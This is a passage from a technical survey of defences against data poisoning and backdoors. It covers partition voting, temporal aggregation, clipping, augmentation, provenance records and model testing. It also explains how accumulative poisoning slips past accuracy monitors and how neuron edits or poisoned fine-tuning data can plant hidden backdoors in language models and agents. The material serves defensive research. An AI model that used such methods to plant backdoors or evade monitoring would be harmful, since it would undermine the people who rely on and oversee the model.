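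On the real datasets, BayesClean beat most other defences once poisons made up more than roughly 20 to 30 per cent of the data. With less poison it was only competitive with them, and on neural networks it sometimes did worse than no defence. The attacks tested were indiscriminate, so an accuracy test on clean data should reveal their damage. The results don't show whether BayesClean would catch the few poisons used in a targeted attack.

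### Updates that prepare the model for a later batch

Some models keep training while they are in use. A recommendation system, for example, may update its parameters whenever a new batch of user feedback arrives. Operators of such systems often watch accuracy and stop the updates if it falls.

Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, designed an attack, also indiscriminate, to get past this check. The attacker first feeds the model a series of altered batches that barely change its accuracy. These make the model so sensitive to a particular later batch that a single update on that batch does great damage. *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery* (2023) notes that spreading the effect over many updates lets the attacker avoid conspicuous changes to individual samples.

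As in gradient matching, one update of size β on a batch S changes the validation loss by about −β⟨g_val, g_S⟩, where g_val and g_S are the gradients for the validation data and the batch. The inner product is normally positive, so the loss falls. The attacker chooses the batches before S to make this product as negative as possible while keeping the validation loss within a small margin of its normal value. The gradient of each altered batch must therefore point partly in the direction of ordinary learning, to preserve accuracy, and partly in a direction that makes the later update on S more harmful.

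Suppose two models each have a validation loss of 0.5, and β is 0.01. For the healthy model, g_val is (1, 2) and g_S is (2, 1). Their dot product is 4, so the update lowers the loss by about 0.04. For the prepared model, g_val is (10, −5) and g_S is (−8, 4). Their dot product is −100, so the update raises the loss by about 1. Accuracy measures performance at the present parameters, which is the same for both models, and doesn't show how either will respond to the next batch.

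The largest effect was a fall in CIFAR-10 accuracy from 82.09 to 27.66 per cent after one update on a clean batch. This experiment simulated federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model and send in parameter changes instead of data. The attacker altered those changes directly, over 1,000 updates. When the attacker could alter only images, the final update lowered accuracy by at most about 12 percentage points, or about 6 if only a tenth of each earlier batch was poisoned. The attacker also needs to know the model's current parameters and to know the final batch in advance.

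Preparing the model did reduce its accuracy slightly. In the federated example, accuracy fell from 83.38 to 82.09 per cent before the final batch. A monitor set to alert below 80 per cent would have missed this drop, though a stricter one might have caught it.

After the collapse, the operator has to restore a copy of the parameters from before the attack began, because the attacker had already prepared the ones in place just before the last update. Inspecting the last batch may reveal nothing, because it can be clean. The operator can also limit the size of every update. In the federated test, a very tight limit kept accuracy at 81 per cent, but tight limits also slow ordinary learning.

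### Limiting when an attacker can act

Most defences assume a limit on the number of poisons, but someone who can post on a website once can often post a thousand times. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, limit the attacker's time instead. They use two measures:

    earliness  =  time when data collection ends − time of the earliest poison + 1

    duration   =  time of the latest poison − time of the earliest poison + 1

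If collection ends in December and an attacker was active in September and October, the earliness is four months and the duration is two. The attacker may add or remove any number of samples in that time, but can't backdate them. A defender who doesn't trust the dates on web pages can use the date the collector first saw each sample.

Wang and Feizi's defence, temporal aggregation, is a version of partition voting that divides the data by date. Each month, the defender trains a new model on the last n months of data. The latest k models then vote on every prediction.

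Suppose n is 1 and k is 24, and the models vote 17 to 7 that a headline belongs under politics rather than travel. An attacker active for four months could have influenced at most four models. Even if all four changed from politics to travel, politics would still win by 13 to 11. Five months of activity could produce a 12 to 12 tie.

If each model trains on more than one month of data, a short attack can reach more models. With n = 12, poison from a four-month attack can enter the training data of 15 models. But if the attack began only four months ago, it can have reached only the latest four models, whatever the value of n.

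This guarantee covers individual predictions, so it applies to targeted attacks. Each model also trains separately, so poison in one month can't prepare a model for a harmful update later, which is how accumulative poisoning works.

Wang and Feizi tested the method by classifying 191,939 news headlines from 2012 to 2017 into 41 categories. With n = 1 and k = 24, a sizeable share of predictions were correct and provably safe against attacks that had begun up to 8 to 11 months earlier, or had lasted up to 6 to 9 months. Accuracy was only slightly below the 54 per cent of a single model trained on the latest month.

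The method depends on old data staying useful. Training a single model on the last 12 months of data instead of the last month lowered its accuracy on world news from 59 to 26 per cent, but raised its accuracy on travel from 52 to 62 per cent. In a field that changes quickly, older models' votes may be less accurate even without poisoning.

The guarantee also fails against an attacker who keeps adding poison for long enough. With 24 monthly models, an attacker who has done so for more than a year may control most of the votes. BackTime's attacker places poison wherever a clean model forecasts badly, which could be anywhere in the record, so a limit on duration would give little protection.

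## Defences that work without finding the poison

Several measures can limit the damage from poisons that screening missed. They change how the model trains, control where its data comes from or test the model after training. Each reduces accuracy or requires extra computation or labour.

### Voting among models trained on separate data

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) proposed a defence with a provable guarantee. The defender divides the training set into k separate parts and trains one model on each. The models then vote on every new input, and the class with the most votes wins.

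A fixed rule assigns each sample to one part of the training set using only the sample's content, such as the sum of an image's pixel values, so adding a sample changes only one part. The defender also fixes the random seeds and the order of the data, so the models trained on the unchanged parts come out identical and one inserted poison can change at most one model's vote.

At worst, that vote moves from the leading class to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. If the leader has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, then r inserted samples can't change the answer as long as

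    n₁ − n₂ − 2r ≥ 0,   which means   r ≤ (n₁ − n₂) / 2

This assumes that the leader wins ties. If the runner-up would win them, the remaining lead has to be at least 1.

Suppose there are 250 parts, and the models vote 150 to 60 for "fish" over "dog", with the other 40 votes spread over other classes. After 45 insertions, the worst possible result is 105 to 105, and "fish" still wins the tie. With 46, it could be 104 to 106, and "dog" would win. So up to 45 inserted samples cannot change the prediction, whatever they contain.

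The defender can compute this guarantee without clean data. If models trained on a suspect dataset vote 150 to 60, and the dataset contains at most 45 inserted poisons, then training without those poisons would have given the same answer. The guarantee also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger alone wouldn't fool models trained on clean data.

With 250 parts, the vote has no guarantee against 500 insertions, because even a unanimous vote withstands only 125. If 500 poisons fell into parts at random, about 216 of the 250 would contain at least one. Altering a sample counts as two changes, because it removes the sample from one part and may add it to another, so the vote in the example withstands only 22 altered images. Many of the CIFAR-10 experiments described earlier altered 500 images, and a guarantee against that many would require at least 2,000 parts of 25 images each.

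### The cost in accuracy

Models trained on so little data are not very accurate. The table gives Levine and Feizi's results on CIFAR-10. The last column is the largest number of insertions or deletions for which at least half of the test images are both correctly classified and provably safe.

| Parts | Images in each part | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
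| 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |

Using more parts raises the highest possible guarantee, but it also makes the models worse, so their votes agree less. With 1,000 parts, the vote is wrong on more than half of the images even without an attack. Handwritten digits are much easier to learn. With 1,200 parts of 50 digits each, accuracy was 95.9 per cent and half of the test images withstood 448 changes.

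Voting loses accuracy quickly as tasks get harder. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) used a small-image version of ImageNet with 1,000 classes. A single model classified 52.5 per cent of images correctly, a vote of three models 35.9 per cent and a vote of sixteen 18.3 per cent. Total training time fell from 5.3 to 2.9 hours because the sixteen networks were narrower, but classifying the test images took about six times as long. Before training the whole set of models, a defender can train one on a small part of the data, and if that model is inaccurate, the vote probably will be too.

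This drawback may be largely unavoidable. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* shows that, if the conjecture described earlier is right, partition voting with the most data-efficient learner comes within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee. The most promising way to improve partition voting is therefore to find models that learn from fewer samples.

### Stronger guarantees from the same data

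*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) divides the data into smaller pieces and gives each piece to several models. The overlap follows a fixed pattern, which makes it harder for an attacker to affect the specific models whose votes matter. This improves the guarantee, but the defender has to train many more models.

*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) changes only the vote, adding a second round in which every model chooses between the top two classes, including models that voted for neither. In the example, if 30 of the 40 other models prefer "fish" to "dog", the second round is 180 to 70, and an attacker needs 56 insertions to overturn it instead of 46. The attacker could also try to push "fish" out of the top two or bring a third class into the second round, so Rezaei and colleagues calculate a limit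 for each route and use the lowest.

With 250 parts on CIFAR-10, models trained on overlapping pieces classified 22.0 per cent of test images correctly and provably would still do so after 40 changes to the training data. Adding the run-off raised this to 26.4 per cent. Training the overlapping models took about 47 hours on one graphics processor, compared with three hours for separate parts. The run-off adds no training.

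Rezaei and colleagues also trained several models on each part and averaged their outputs before the run-off. With 50 parts, doubling the number of models per part from 16 to 32 increased the share of CIFAR-10 images that were safe against 20 changes from 27.5 to 47.6 per cent. The same doubling added less than half a percentage point on traffic signs, so the large jump on CIFAR-10 may be a special case.

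The guarantee is much stronger if the attacker can change only labels. Every model can then learn features from all the images and use only the labels in its own part. With 1,000 parts, Levine and Feizi's vote was 89 per cent accurate on CIFAR-10, and its predictions for half of the test images were guaranteed not to change even if 392 labels were changed. The stronger guarantee doesn't cover clean-label poisons, which alter the images.

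In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption that one wrong label can change any model's vote. Suppose ten models vote 8 to 2. The attacker has to change four votes, so the usual guarantee covers three wrong labels. If the defender can prove that changing the vote of any of the eight models takes at least 30 wrong labels, the guarantee covers 119. On CIFAR-10, ten models with such proven minimums withstood up to 26.5 per cent more wrong labels at the median test image than 1,000 models without them. The main results are for infinitely wide networks, a mathematical idealisation for which these minimums are easier to calculate.

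*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends the vote to graphs, where samples are linked and one false link could otherwise affect several parts. It places each link in exactly one part, using information that the attacker can't alter.

### What the vote does beyond its guarantee

The guarantee assumes that a single poison is enough to take over a model, which is rarely true. Wang and Feizi therefore tested the vote against far more poisons than the guarantee covers, which is at most eight changes with 16 models. They stamped some of the 1.28 million training images with either a large patch or a single pixel and relabelled them.

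| Trigger | Poisons | Attack success, one model | Attack success, vote of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large patch | 32 | 70.3% | 22.5% |
| Large patch | 128 | 95.0% | 83.5% |
| Large patch | 1,281 | 99.5% | 99.0% |
| Single pixel | 1,281 | 67.4% | 0.4% |
| Single pixel | 3,843 | 80.9% | 2.1% |

Splitting the data among several models gives each one fewer poisoned examples, but in roughly the same proportion. Voting among the models therefore helps if the attack needs a certain number of poisoned examples in each model's training data. Each of the 16 models received about 80 of the 1,281 poisoned examples, which was enough for it to learn the large patch but not the single pixel. Splitting should weaken an attack much less if the attack depends on the proportion of poisoned examples, as Phantom Transfer seems to.

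### Voting with language models

Ghitu and Wicker (2026) adapted the vote to fine-tuning in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*. A pretrained language model can learn a new task from few examples, so splitting the data into small parts does less harm. They divided 50,000 examples of an agent choosing software tools into 500 parts and fine-tuned a copy of a small model on each.

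A defender often cares more about preventing a dangerous answer than about preventing any change at all. Suppose 400 models vote for "check balance", 90 for "show history" and 10 for "transfer money". An attacker must change at least 156 votes to make "show history" win, but at least 196 to make "transfer money" win. Ghitu and Wicker calculate the second kind of limit, which applies to a given harmful output.

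For the median request, an attacker would have to corrupt at least 249 examples, or 0.5 per cent of the fine-tuning data, to change the tool chosen by the vote of 500 models. This guarantee applies even when the vote chooses the wrong tool. The vote picked the right tool 67 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent before fine-tuning. Running all 500 models in turn on one graphics processor raised the response time from 0.3 to 150 seconds, although running them in parallel on enough processors could bring it back down. The guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data, because a backdoor in the pretrained model would be in all 500 copies.

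Ghitu and Wicker also tested 20 models against an attack that poisoned a tenth of the data used to teach models which answers people prefer. The attack tried to insert a chosen name or topic into answers. At the more random of two output settings, it succeeded between 3 and 49 per cent of the time against single models and at most 6 per cent against the vote. One likely reason the vote helped is that the models vote on every token, so the name appears only if enough of them choose it at the same point. A trigger that makes every model produce the same token might still succeed against the vote.

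### Limiting how far one sample can move the model

Partition voting needs many models, but a defender can also limit each sample's influence within a single one. Gradient clipping shortens any gradient longer than a chosen length C, and the defender then adds random noise to the total:

    new w  =  w + (α/B) [ Σ gᵢ × min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + noise ]

Here α is the step size, B is the number of samples in the batch and gᵢ is the gradient of sample i. As in the earlier formulas, gᵢ points towards lower loss (the opposite of the textbook sign), so training adds it. No sample can move the parameters by more than αC/B in one step, however unusual it is.

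The limit applies to each sample separately, so the combined gradient of several poisons can exceed it. A hundred gradients clipped to length C add up to about 10C if their directions are unrelated, but to 100C if they all point the same way. If that direction stays the same from step to step, the poisons' effect grows in proportion to the number of steps, whereas independent noise grows only with the square root of that number. Gradient matching is designed to make the poisons' combined gradient point in a direction that helps the attacker.

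Clipping combined with enough noise gives a formal guarantee called differential privacy, which also weakens as the number of poisoned samples grows. Suppose that adding one sample can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 1.1, and that clean training would misclassify the target 1 per cent of the time. One poisoned sample can then raise that probability to at most 1.1 per cent, and ten can raise it to at most 2.6 per cent. With fifty, the calculated limit is 117 per cent, so the guarantee no longer restricts the attack.

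*On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) tested gradient clipping against uncoordinated and coordinated indiscriminate attacks on a simple two-class model. When poisons equal to 40 per cent of the clean data had random wrong labels, clipping reduced the relative loss of accuracy from 2.8 to 1.1 per cent. When an optimiser designed the poisons, the tightest clipping limit reported for that attack increased the loss from 17.8 to 21.7 per cent. In a separate test with a patch trigger, the poisons' gradients differed clearly from clean ones at the start of retraining, but the difference had mostly disappeared by the end, which left little for clipping to remove.

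### Mixing and cutting the training images

Strong data augmentation changes the images during training. Mixup averages two or more images and their labels. Cutout blanks out a random rectangle, and CutMix fills the rectangle with part of another image. MaxUp makes several altered versions of an image and trains on the one with the highest loss. All of these make it harder for a network to fit an exception around one target.

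*Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues, 2020) tested these methods and clipping against the gradient-matching attack on CIFAR-10, with a poison budget of 1 per cent. The adaptive attacker designed the poisons on a network trained with the same defence. All figures are percentages.

| Training method | Success, ordinary attack | Success, adaptive attack | Accuracy |
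|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crops and flips | 90 | 90 | 92.1 |
| Clipping, little noise | 77 | 86 | 91.3 |
| Clipping, more noise | 1 | 40 | 81.6 |
| Mixup, two images | 45 | 72 | 91.5 |
| Mixup, four images | 5 | 55 | 87.5 |
| CutMix | 75 | 60 | 91.6 |
| Cutout | 60 | 81 | 91.6 |
| MaxUp with cutout | 5 | 20 | 86.1 |

The paper's title promises protection without a loss of accuracy, but the table supports this only in part. The methods that cost less than one percentage point still let the adaptive attack succeed at least 60 per cent of the time. MaxUp did best against that attack and cost six points. Borgnia and colleagues give 20 runs for each result, so differences of 10 or 15 points may be chance. (Some of the percentages can't come from 20 successes or failures, so the number of runs must have varied.)

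CutMix was more useful against a small visible patch, because it often cuts the patch out or breaks it up. When the attacker put the patch on every image in one class, CutMix lowered the attack's success rate from 100 to 36 per cent and raised clean accuracy from 85 to 94 per cent. The network apparently had to learn what the class looked like instead of relying on the patch. Mixup had no effect in this test, since it leaves the whole patch visible. *DP-InstaHide* (2021) reports a larger reduction with CutMix, from 98.3 to 14.1 per cent. These results may not apply to a trigger spread over the whole image, like that of Narcissus, because part of it would survive any cut.

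### Knowing where the data came from

Provenance is a record of where each sample came from and who has changed it since. In *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft account published in November, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) explain that developers of coding agents need such records because poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's parameters) can lead to an attacker's code running on somebody else's machine. A developer who checks the data but downloads the starting model from an unknown source could therefore still be using a poisoned checkpoint.

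Labels need a record of their source too. In the malware study, Yang, Wang and colleagues point out that ordinary users can submit files to VirusTotal and subscribers can later download files with the service's verdicts. If a dataset's record gives only "VirusTotal" as the source, nobody can tell which files came from strangers.

A publisher can protect a dataset by signing it. The publisher computes a cryptographic hash of the files and signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature shows that the files haven't changed since the key holder signed them, but they may already have been poisoned by then.

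Comparing a new version of a dataset with an earlier trusted copy, as described for web data, also shows how many samples have changed, which partition voting can't do by itself. The guarantee in the example covers up to 45 changes, but a defender who has only the suspect dataset has to guess how many poisons it contains. If the comparison finds only 40 insertions and deletions, the answer is safe even if all of them are malicious.

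Reliable source records could strengthen the vote further. If the defender puts all of a contributor's data into the same part, a poisoner can change only one vote, no matter how many samples they supply. The vote of 150 to 60 would then withstand 45 malicious contributors. But this works only if an attacker can't pose as hundreds of people. Temporal aggregation applies the same idea but groups data by date instead of by contributor.

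### Testing the finished model

Many tests look for a hidden trigger. The defender takes some clean inputs and searches, for each class y, for the smallest change that makes the model put all of them in y:

    δ = argmin over δ of   Σ ℓ(x + δ, y; ŵ) + λ × size(δ)

Here λ sets how heavily the search penalises large changes. If nine classes each need at least 60 changed pixels and the tenth needs only four, the tenth may have a backdoor. This search can miss triggers that are large or vary from image to image, and it can flag natural features, such as the antlers that make a clean model predict "deer". It can't find targeted attacks, because they have no trigger. For language models, there are far too many possible phrases to search them all.

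A defender who has the model from before fine-tuning can compare internal activations instead. Both versions process the same inputs, and the defender measures how far each feature vector has moved:

    change(x)  =  ‖ h_after(x) − h_before(x) ‖

Fine-tuning changes almost everything in a model a little, so the defender looks for inputs or directions with unusually large changes. Comparing the fine-tuned model with the original can reveal what fine-tuning added, but not a backdoor that was already in the original. It may also miss a new backdoor if none of the test inputs activates it. Audits of Phantom Transfer models had similar trouble with the backdoor version.

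Some backdoors come from direct edits to a model rather than from its training data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how editing fewer than ten neurons could give a capable agent a hidden behaviour. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* that the technique, called Lazarus, needs no retraining. A clean training set is therefore no evidence that the model file is safe. Microsoft also found that agents based on the most capable models can spot such edits, and a defender with a signed original can compare the two files. We can't infer much from either result about finding a backdoor learned from poisoned data, because training usually changes parameters throughout the model.

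A clean test result is evidence about inputs like the ones tested. If 3,000 inputs drawn at random from normal use produce no harmful answers, the defender can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in 1,000 normal inputs would produce one. But a targeted attack may affect one input in a billion, and an attacker's trigger may never occur in normal use. The most direct test for a targeted attack is to run the model on inputs the defender has already identified as critical and check each answer.

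| Measure | Attacks it addresses | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partition voting | Any poisoning with few enough changes for the lead, with or without a trigger | Larger numbers of poisons; a backdoor in a shared pretrained model | Accuracy, and many models to run |
| Clipping with noise | A few poisons with unusually large gradients | Many poisons pushing in the same direction | About 10 points of accuracy at the setting that stopped ordinary gradient matching |
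| Strong augmentation | Gradient matching; small patches, with CutMix | Adaptive attackers; possibly triggers spread over the image | Up to 6 points of accuracy against gradient matching |
| Source records and signatures | Data, labels or checkpoints from untrusted sources; tampering after signing | Poison present before signing; trusted sources that an attacker has misled | Record-keeping |
| Comparison with a trusted copy | Samples or parameters changed since that copy | Poison already in the copy | Checking many harmless changes |
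| Trigger search | Backdoors with a small, fixed trigger | Targeted attacks; large, varied or natural triggers | A separate search for each class |
| Comparing activations | Backdoors added during fine-tuning that the test inputs activate | Backdoors in the original model; triggers nobody tries | A trusted earlier model |
| Testing critical inputs | Targeted attacks on inputs the defender has listed | Attacks on every other input | Correct answers for the whole list |
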